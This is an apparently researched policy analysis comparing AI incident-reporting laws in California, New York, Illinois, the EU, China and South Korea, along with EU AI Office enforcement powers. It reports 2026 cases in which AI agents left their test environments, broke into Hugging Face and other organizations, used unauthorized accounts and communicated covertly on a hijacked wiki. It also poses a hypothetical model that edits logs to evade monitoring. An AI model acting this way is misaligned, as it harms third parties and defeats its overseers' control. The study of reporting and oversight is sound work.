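These conditions leave out some obvious cases. Suppose criminals with an ordinary customer account direct Model C, step by step, through an attack on a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer would not have to report the death in any of the three states, because nobody has stolen the weights, the developer has not lost control, the model has not deceived anyone, and a single death in an attack directed by humans does not legally count as a catastrophe. In the EU, a developer that follows the Code would have to report it within ten days.

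It is also unclear how much harm the catastrophe category requires. If a model helps with a biological attack that could have killed thousands but kills three, the developer could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialized. The state could reply that it did, and that the law requires only "harm". Arnold and Llerena seem to read the category as requiring the full 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

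New York's legislature originally wanted a wider definition. The earlier text on the New York State Senate site covered the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorized use of a model, and a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". These events counted even if they hurt no one, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the final version adopted California's definition instead.

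California's whistleblower provisions contain a second, wider definition of an incident, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces. It also covers foundation models below the compute threshold and thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not widen what the company must report.

### Reporting a model's deception

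Only the deception category can require a report before anyone is hurt. Suppose Model C, while writing code inside the company, edits a log to hide from monitoring software that it copied restricted files. To conclude that it must report the edit, the developer has to find that the edit was deceptive, was meant to subvert monitoring, happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

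Arnold and Llerena, writing after AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into another company's systems in July 2026, object that the conditions are open to dispute and must all be met. Deception is hard to define if it depends on a model's "intentions", and a developer often can't tell whether an event indicates greater danger without investigating it. Governments collect incident reports partly to find that out. A cautious company would probably report the edited log anyway, but a less cautious one could call the edit a clumsy attempt to tidy up files, and the state would have no report with which to check that explanation.

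### Deadlines and recipients

The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, including the developer of Model B, which has only $300 million in revenue. In California, the developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, according to the section of the statute on Counsel Stack. New York allows 72 hours, and the March 2026 amendment kept that deadline, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports there go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but the developer must report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

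The reporting period also starts at different points in New York and California. When Governor Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025, City & State New York (2025) wrote that companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours even if they only reasonably believed it had occurred. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that is still investigating can argue that the period has not started.

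All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and Illinois, this notice goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If thieves steal Model C's weights and announce that they will attack a hospital tomorrow, the theft has not yet injured anyone, so the 24-hour duty does not clearly apply.

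For the theft in the previous section, the developer's first report under the EU's Code was due on day 11, five days after it discovered the theft. In the three states, the theft becomes reportable only because a patient died in the hospital attack. The developer learned of the death on day 24. If the attack happened in 2027, when all three laws will be in force, the developer would have to alert a suitable authority by day 25 if patients were still in danger. It would also have to report to New York and Illinois by day 27 and to California's emergency office by day 39, four weeks after its first report to the AI Office was due.

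### What a report contains and who can read it

A Californian report needs only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. IRMI, an insurance publisher, gives the same list for New York. A developer that learns more can choose whether to file an amended report, whereas the EU's Code requires regular updates and a root cause analysis. Arnold and Llerena note that such a short report can omit details such as how the company detected the problem, how long that took and whether similar events had happened before.

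Members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal run by California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that even a vague description might identify one, so the office may publish very little.

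That would count against California under the criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which compares national and regional arrangements. Besides an official reporting channel and a legal duty to report, the criteria include coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing information, and published official records of how authorities handled specific incidents.

### China's cybersecurity rules

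China's fastest reporting duty comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours. The rules cover damage to networks, information systems and data, whatever the cause.

These rules therefore apply to an AI developer as a network operator. A Chinese laboratory would have to report within hours if hackers broke into its servers and caused enough damage, even if it had never released a model. It would have no cybersecurity incident to report if its chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent while the servers ran normally.

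Guidelines from the national standards committee TC260 come closer to covering the models themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe them as China's first attempt at an emergency response plan for generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. However, they are guidance for companies and do not make every dangerous output a reportable incident.

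China's generative AI measures of 2023 add a duty to report illegal content to the authorities and to give users a way to report problems. Because of this duty, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted China and the EU as the only two jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), however, found no AI-specific mandate outside the EU and California as of May 2026. The difference seems to depend on whether forbidden text or images count as an "incident". A duty to report such content helps the state control it, but would reveal little about a model that escaped its developer's control.

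### South Korea's missing channel

South Korea requires developers of large-scale AI to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Schwab and colleagues found that neither the AI Basic Act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting a serious incident when it happens. The science ministry's draft notice may fill part of this gap.

South Korea's 2026 guidelines for AI in finance ask financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately about any actual or potential AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk. The guidelines are voluntary and apply to banks and similar firms, so they don't cover model developers outside finance.

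Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. The Korean financial guidelines specify a recipient and a trigger, but no deadline or consequence. China's cybersecurity rules are more complete but have a different weakness, which Schwab and colleagues found in several countries that use older reporting systems for AI. These systems keep their original triggers, so an AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone.

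Of the twenty jurisdictions covered, which exclude the United States and China, only the EU has a binding requirement in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. The United Kingdom's only text addressed to providers is a non-binding evaluation template, and Japan's provisions apply to public bodies and their suppliers.

### The OECD and G7 schemes

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, is a standard way to describe an event, so that records from different countries can be compared. It does not oblige anyone to file a report. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The kinds of harm resemble the EU's, but they do not have to be serious, and they include violations of labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD also collects incidents itself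 by searching news reports, so it finds only those that journalists have covered.

The other is the G7 questionnaire, which covers companies' general practices. A company can use it to explain how it would handle a theft of model weights, but does not have to disclose an actual theft. The answers help readers compare companies' procedures but provide almost no warning of incidents.

| Regime | Trigger | Harm required? | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal deployment |
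|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, top-tier models | Serious incident | Yes; the Code adds theft of weights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Only as part of other reports | Unclear if the model is not on the market |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if urgent | Only some deception | Yes |
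| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 if urgent | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Only some deception | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 if urgent | Emergency agency and attorney general; another suitable authority if urgent | Only some deception | Yes |
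| China | Cybersecurity incident; illegal content | Damage to networks or data; none for illegal content | 1 or 4 hours for most cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace regulator and other authorities | No | Cybersecurity incidents only |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | No duty to report single incidents | – | – | Science ministry receives risk-management results | No | Not specified |
| OECD common framework (voluntary) | AI incident | Yes | None | None fixed | Classed separately as "hazards" | Yes |
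| G7 reporting scheme (voluntary) | Questionnaire, not incidents | No | None for incidents | Public | General practices only | General practices only |

### Small incidents, near misses and irreversible harm

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident in one country should set off an international response. It arranges them in a flowchart and works through ten documented incidents and some invented variants. It also compares California's law with the EU's and finds three gaps that the two share.

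Neither regime adds up small incidents. Suppose a flaw lets copies of Model C, acting without human oversight, steal $30,000 from each of 40,000 bank accounts over several months. The total is $1.2 billion, but California's threshold applies to "a single incident". The developer must report the thefts if the shared flaw makes them one incident, but not if each counts separately, because each is far below the threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem because nobody has settled when one AI incident ends and the next begins.

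Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period. Developers could do this for their own models, but only someone who receives reports from several companies could see a pattern across their models. California's emergency office could look for such patterns in the reports it receives, but under the current definition it will not receive reports of the small incidents that make them up.

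The study also found no duty to report near misses in either regime. This is slightly overstated for California, where a model's deception can be reportable before it causes harm. But a company does not have to report a narrowly prevented attack, or a theft of weights that it reverses in time.

The remaining gap is irreversible harm. The EU definition mentions irreversibility only for critical infrastructure, and California's does not mention it at all. Stolen weights are the clearest case, because thieves can copy them indefinitely. A report made only after someone is injured would miss the period when a warning would help most, and the developer may never learn what the thieves did with the model. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation for the theft of a dangerous model's weights, for expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, and for a model that evades its developer's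 control, even if no one has been harmed.

International health law offers a precedent. Governments must notify the World Health Organization of any case of four named diseases, including smallpox and SARS. For other outbreaks, officials answer four questions, including how serious the outbreak is and whether it risks spreading internationally. If the answer to at least two is yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours, and they can do so before confirming the cause.

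The ten walkthroughs show how the wording of a rule would apply to known events, but they don't measure how often companies will fail to report. The gaps follow from the legal texts and don't depend on which events were sampled. How much a gap matters depends on the purpose of the law. California wanted to learn about catastrophes, so its law deliberately excludes most smaller harms. That purpose is a weaker justification for excluding the theft of model weights.

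### Lessons from other industries

Wei and Heim studied how nine American industries report incidents, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and railways. They reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices: its goal, who files and receives reports, which types of incident count, how close to actual harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards.

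The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. A system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but Wei and Heim found few that did both well. People are less willing to describe their own errors to an agency that can fine them.

In aviation's best-known system, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA, which has no power over them, has collected voluntary safety reports since 1975. NASA removes names, and the regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports. American railways copied the model, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

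Mandatory reporting works better for severe events, provided that the definitions are clear. American states, for example, require companies to report data breaches, but some exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by about 13 percent. The terms "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" in the frontier laws are at least as open to interpretation.

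Wei and Heim did not calculate whether AI incident reporting would be worth its cost. They also left out security incidents such as the theft of model weights, so their evidence is most relevant to accidents and harmful behaviour. An industry with a handful of frontier developers may also behave differently from one with hundreds of hospitals or railways.

### How much should developers report?

The case for broader reporting rests largely on how few incidents cause major harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. A rule limited to major harm would have missed nearly all the evidence of what was going wrong. The same may be true of frontier AI, where early reports are also needed so that lessons don't have to come from the worst outcomes.

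Because near misses are so common, reports of them could overload a small state office. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events, so ten harmful events a year could come with 3,000 near misses. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could produce far more if every blocked request for dangerous information counted. The office could not read all the reports and might miss a serious warning.

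This is a good argument against a vague duty to report anything that might have gone wrong, but a poor one against adding a few well-defined events. Thefts of frontier weights should be rare, as should cases where a model leaves its test environment and reaches an outside system. Arnold and Llerena suggest more triggers as long as the reports stay short, with a simple notice first and details later. Less urgent events, such as near misses, could go into periodic reports, since an office could read a quarterly summary from each developer much more easily than thousands of separate notices.

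Self-incrimination is the more difficult objection. American companies have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves, but they can still choose not to look closely for problems. California's statute exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not promise that the state will not use them against the developer. Illinois discourages candour even more, because developers must report to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them under the act. That may be appropriate after a death, when the public has a strong interest in accountability, but it would be a bad arrangement for near misses.

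A separate channel for near misses would follow the aviation model more closely if it were run by a body without enforcement powers and its reports could not be used to impose penalties. The railway experience suggests that developers should be required to take part. Legal protection would need limits, so that a company could not escape responsibility for a serious incident by calling it a near miss. But relying on penalties alone does harm that regulators cannot easily see. Wei and Heim report that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear that a court will read them, which would leave investigators with less evidence after a disaster.

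## Did the reporting laws cover the 2026 incidents?

California's reporting law probably did not cover the 2026 incidents, and the EU AI Act only arguably did. That year, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic's models entered several outside organizations, and OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. None of the companies reported any injuries, which rules out most of the categories in the American laws. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

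### Who was affected, and who disclosed what

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with the usual safeguards reduced. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but by 8 July some of the agents had got online, and they searched for answers to their test. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained "limited private data", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

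Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. Its own security alert came on 19 July, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. It informed Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the attack. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, repeating one of the attacks and copying private test data from Hugging Face into a public data set. OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to add that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

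Anthropic began disclosing its cases on 30 July. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

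Outside researchers discovered the wiki case. For two months, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another on a dormant German-language site, writing about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This happened in the spring, but OpenAI did not confirm it until 5 September. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

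News reports disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. TNW, citing Reuters, writes that a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* described the incident as unreported. OpenAI probably did file a report, since the spokesperson also commented on what such reports should contain, but the date is unknown.

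### The American states

Only California's law was in force at the time. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so similar cases in 2027 would raise the same questions in those states.

Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the Hugging Face case soon after OpenAI's first announcement. Three of the four categories require actual harm, but nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Only the deception category remained, and an incident must meet all of its conditions. The table extends their analysis to the other two cases.

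| Condition | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguably | No sign of this | Arguably |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| The incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Doubtful | Very doubtful |

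OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This could count as deception, but the models may only have been using every available means to solve the task. In July, outsiders could not tell whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

OpenAI's August account adds evidence both for and against the view that the agents deceived their developer. The agents communicated through channels they were not supposed to have, and one noted in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". But an agent can knowingly break a rule without deceiving its developer, and this one recorded its doubts in reasoning that OpenAI could read.

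The condition about testing is easier to meet. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill on set tasks, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company. They consider the last condition the hardest to meet. Better autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach that injured nobody falls far short of a catastrophe as the law defines it.

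Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The state could have taken a broader view, since the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Snow's opinion does not bind a court, but other developers will probably rely on it because his office receives the reports.

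If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it in California, 15 days after it made the connection to Hugging Face. New York and Illinois would have required a report within 72 hours, by 23 July. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July, before both deadlines, and gave more information than a state report requires. A reporting duty would therefore have made little difference in July, but it could have mattered for the wiki, which OpenAI stayed silent about for weeks.

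The Anthropic cases are less likely to meet the states' definition because the company found no concealment. In the wiki case, the agents may have escaped OpenAI's monitoring, but messages on a website are poor evidence that the risk of mass casualties increased. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no such breakout had clearly met the definition by the end of November.

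They also found no federal law that clearly requires a report. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website while testing a practice form. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. It then put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The practices that federal agencies published the next day are voluntary.

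### Did the incidents cause a harm that counts in the EU?

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the state laws, but an incident must still cause one of four kinds to count. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face attack arguably caused none. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and there was no clear infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They add that the European Commission has described cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance.

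By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The strongest argument that there was a reportable harm probably concerns fundamental rights. Personal data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents obtained private data and used other people's login credentials. If any of that data identified a person, the incident may have led to an infringement of EU data protection law. That could count as a reportable harm on a literal reading of the Act, but probably not under the Commission's draft guidance, which focuses on large-scale interference.

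The answer is clearer for signatories of the Code, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because breaking into another company's servers is naturally described as a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code's five-day deadline would have required OpenAI to send a first report on the Hugging Face incident by 25 July. OpenAI did notify the AI Office of that incident. Constantin cites a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily before the Office made formal requests. The word "voluntarily" leaves open whether either company thought it had a legal duty.

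The wiki case is much weaker. TNW points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm. The site's owner might claim damage to property, but the wiki was already dormant, so the owner lost little use of it. A report about the wiki may therefore have been a precaution by OpenAI rather than an admission that the Act required one.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

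Even if the harm were clear, the EU AI Act's reporting rules might not apply, because the research model was not on the market. The Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time.

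Zhang Ying, a writer for China's *Internet Law Review*, argues in an article republished by Huxiu (2026) that these definitions leave a gap, because the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents apply only once it has reached the market. Suppose Model C's developer is testing an unreleased successor, Model D. On Zhang's reading, Model D is not yet legally a GPAI model, so Article 55 would not require a report even if the model escaped and shut down a hospital.

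Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, attributes the problem to the law's design. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), he says the AI Act is product legislation and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market". An escaped research model has affected outsiders though nobody supplied it to them. Gori sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

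The Commission takes the broader view. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act's text partly supports this. Article 55 expressly covers risks from developing a model, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is finished. These provisions would have little effect if every duty began on the day of release.

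Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases. She considers the question especially important because companies increasingly use AI internally to develop more AI. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but wants it to have more political support and expertise. But his examples of those powers include restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market", so they don't show what the Office can do about a model that is never placed on that market.

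Recital 97 of the Act, which explains the model rules, contains support for both sides. It exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights, and it says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But it also repeats that the duties should not cover models used for research and development before they go on the market.

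A separate exemption covers research and testing, but not tests in real-world conditions. That exclusion gives the Commission only limited help, because it refers to a planned, temporary trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan a trial on Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that a company should not be able to rely on a laboratory exemption once its agents are operating on someone else's servers, but that argument rests more on the law's purpose than on its wording.

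The narrow reading is therefore stronger for a model that a company uses only in experiments than for one it uses in ordinary work. If Model D writes code for products that the developer sells, its use is no longer just research, and the model may be essential to a service for customers. Internal deployment covers many uses, and the legal answer could differ between them.

OpenAI cannot easily use the research exclusion for the Hugging Face incident, because the exclusion covers models before they are placed on the market and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might argue that the version it tested, with reduced safeguards, was a separate research model, but that argument is weak because the Commission treats a company's later work on a model as part of the same model's life. OpenAI might also say that Sol played a minor part, but Sol's agents copied private data into a public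 data set, and the Act covers indirect contributions to harm.

A released model's involvement would also help explain why someone might consider the Hugging Face case reportable but doubt that the next case will be. If only the research model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the attack. Even with Sol involved, a company could try to report only what the released model did, which would leave out most of the attack.

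How the Commission treats a model's lifecycle could also extend the law's reach. Developers often build several models from one initial training run. If OpenAI built the research model from the same base as a model it sells, the Commission could argue that the two are legally one model that was already on the market. This argument would fail if OpenAI trained the research model separately. A company's duty to report could therefore depend on a technical choice that has little to do with how dangerous its agents are.

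Whether the reporting laws covered Anthropic's incidents also depends on which models were involved and whether the company had released them. TNW notes that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly addressed this question for the agents on the wiki.

| Case | California's law | EU AI Act | The Code's likely deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not reportable; a state official agreed | Disputed, but stronger because a released model took part | 5 days |
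| Anthropic's tests | Probably not reportable | Disputed; depends on the harm and on which models took part | 5 days |
| German wiki | Probably not reportable | Doubtful, with no demonstrated harm | None that clearly applies |

### What counts as undue delay

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents on the wiki, so the company may not have been late in the spring. Its failure to notice 18,000 posts raises a separate question about its monitoring.

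The more awkward period is between when OpenAI's leaders learned of the wiki and when the company confirmed it on 5 September. If they learned of it on 15 August, to take a hypothetical date, a five-day deadline would have ended on 20 August and a 15-day one on 30 August, both before the company publicly acknowledged the event. But if the wiki caused no listed harm, OpenAI could argue that neither deadline applied.

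Some employees may also know things that others in the company don't. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of those messages, and the tests resumed. If a reporting period starts only when senior managers understand an incident, poor internal communication gives the company more time to report. It would make more sense to start it when an employee responsible for safety or security has reasonable grounds for concern.

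The company also decides first whether an event counts, and if it decides that the event does not, the AI Office receives nothing to check. This may have happened with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages that OpenAI's agents used in May. The site closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

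A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not send the AI Office a formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm researchers' claims that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. It is disputed whether the Act required a report, though Soares says it did. OpenAI may have had no duty to report if its account is right, but if the researchers are right, the incident looks much more like a cybersecurity breach, which a signatory of the Code should have reported.

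OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The company apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting for a complete investigation. In September it also promised to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). The promise is voluntary, so OpenAI can still change the deadline or decide that an event isn't covered.

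### Proposed remedies and their costs

Arnold and Llerena would no longer require a reportable event to involve harm, deception or loss of control. They would ask whether the event is likely to change what governments understand about the risks. Examples include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. All three 2026 incidents would qualify under this test.

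That test makes sense for regulators, but it leaves companies unsure what to report, because what surprises one engineer may seem routine to another. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency refine the rules over time and stop requiring reports of events it already understands well. Changing rules would be harder for companies to plan for than a fixed statutory list.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A similar amendment in the EU would settle most of the dispute about unreleased models, but it would also cover small events. The State Department processed none of the incomplete visa applications, for example, but they came from a model that had left its practice environment. A developer with thousands of test runs might have to examine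 many similar events to decide which to report.

Periodic reports would reduce this burden. Arnold and Llerena cite the evaluation group METR's argument that regular reports save time and spare companies from rushing their assessments before a release. An OpenAI report on internal incidents due on 30 June could have included the unauthorized internet access in late May, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the team would have had to record the event and pass it on. If the rule had left staff to decide whether the event was important, they might not have reported it.

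Periodic reports, like California's summaries on internal use, are only as good as the risk assessments behind them. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum standards for these assessments, a company under a reporting duty can benefit from doing a less rigorous one, or none. Such standards would reduce that incentive but add compliance work.

Reports about internal models raise stronger concerns about secrecy than reports about products because they may reveal a company's research plans or security flaws that attackers could still use. When OpenAI made its first announcement, it was still working with a software supplier to fix one of the flaws its agents had exploited. Keeping reports confidential can reduce this risk, and Arnold and Llerena would also allow companies to combine and anonymize some of them. However, an official who notices a worrying pattern in anonymous reports may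 not know which company to question.

Writing very early reports can distract the people trying to stop an attack. That justifies keeping the first notice short, but not delaying it until an investigation ends, as the Australian case shows.

GovAI would also require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and would specify which data developers must preserve. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it. An investigator with legal powers could have pursued that question, but would have needed access to confidential systems and internal messages. That is a substantial intrusion, which is a reason to limit compulsory investigations to serious cases.

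Some incidents would go unreported even under these rules because the developer would not know that its agents were involved. By the time OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but could not identify the model. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers. That would let a victim alert the right company and the authorities, but agents that can break out of a test environment might also be able to remove whatever identifies them.

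## What can the EU AI Office make a developer do?

The AI Office can require the developer of a GPAI model to hand over documents, open the model to outside testers, reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office cannot search a developer's premises in a case about a model, but since July 2026 it has been able to do so in cases about certain products built on models.

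### Part of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital policy department, not an independent agency. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 88* page states that the Commission has "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on GPAI models and must entrust this work to the Office. Under the Act's definitions, any reference to the Office means the Commission, and the Office's orders and fines are legally Commission decisions.

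National authorities cannot enforce the model rules themselves, so France could not fine Mistral, a French company, for a weak risk assessment. These authorities do supervise most AI systems, so *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls the arrangement a "hybrid enforcement model".

Under Article 88, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, a national authority can still ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider if the authority needs this for its own work. It can also ask for information. For example, German officials investigating the applicant ranker in 2028 might get stuck because the developer of the underlying model will not explain how it trained the model. If they ask the Office for help, it must within 30 days give them any information it considers relevant.

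The Scientific Panel can put more pressure on the Office by sending it a qualified alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the top tier. The panel's 60 members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, with at most three from any country, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 votes when the panel is full, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

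The AI Board represents the member states, one of which chairs it. It gives opinions on qualified alerts, and the Office must consult it before evaluating a model, but the Board has no veto. The Advisory Forum passes on the views of companies, civil society and academics, but it cannot start a case under the articles on model enforcement.

### From dialogue to a formal request

The Office monitors providers continuously, whether or not it suspects a breach. If something is unclear, the Office usually starts with an informal exchange with the provider's staff, which it calls a technical compliance dialogue. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a European Commission FAQ, describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where they are not enough. A dialogue produces no decision, so the provider has nothing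 to challenge in court.

The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before each of the formal steps. The Office can skip it.

The first formal step is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documents that providers are already required to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a violation. For example, it could ask the developer of Model C for the full records of its 50 hacking tests and its reasons for choosing a safety margin of a quarter. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its tasks.

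The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the provider must supply, the deadline and the possible fines. The Act sets no standard deadline. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline passes and give reasons, and the Commission will consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. Lawyers may answer for their client, but the client is responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

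A provider that thinks a request is unlawful can probably ask the EU courts to annul it, since the threat of a fine gives the request legal effect. Under the EU treaties, the provider normally has two months to file, and filing does not suspend the request unless the court orders a suspension. The provider can challenge the binding decisions described below in the same way.

### Access to the model

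According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can test a model itself when the documents are not enough to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks from a top-tier model, for instance after a qualified alert.

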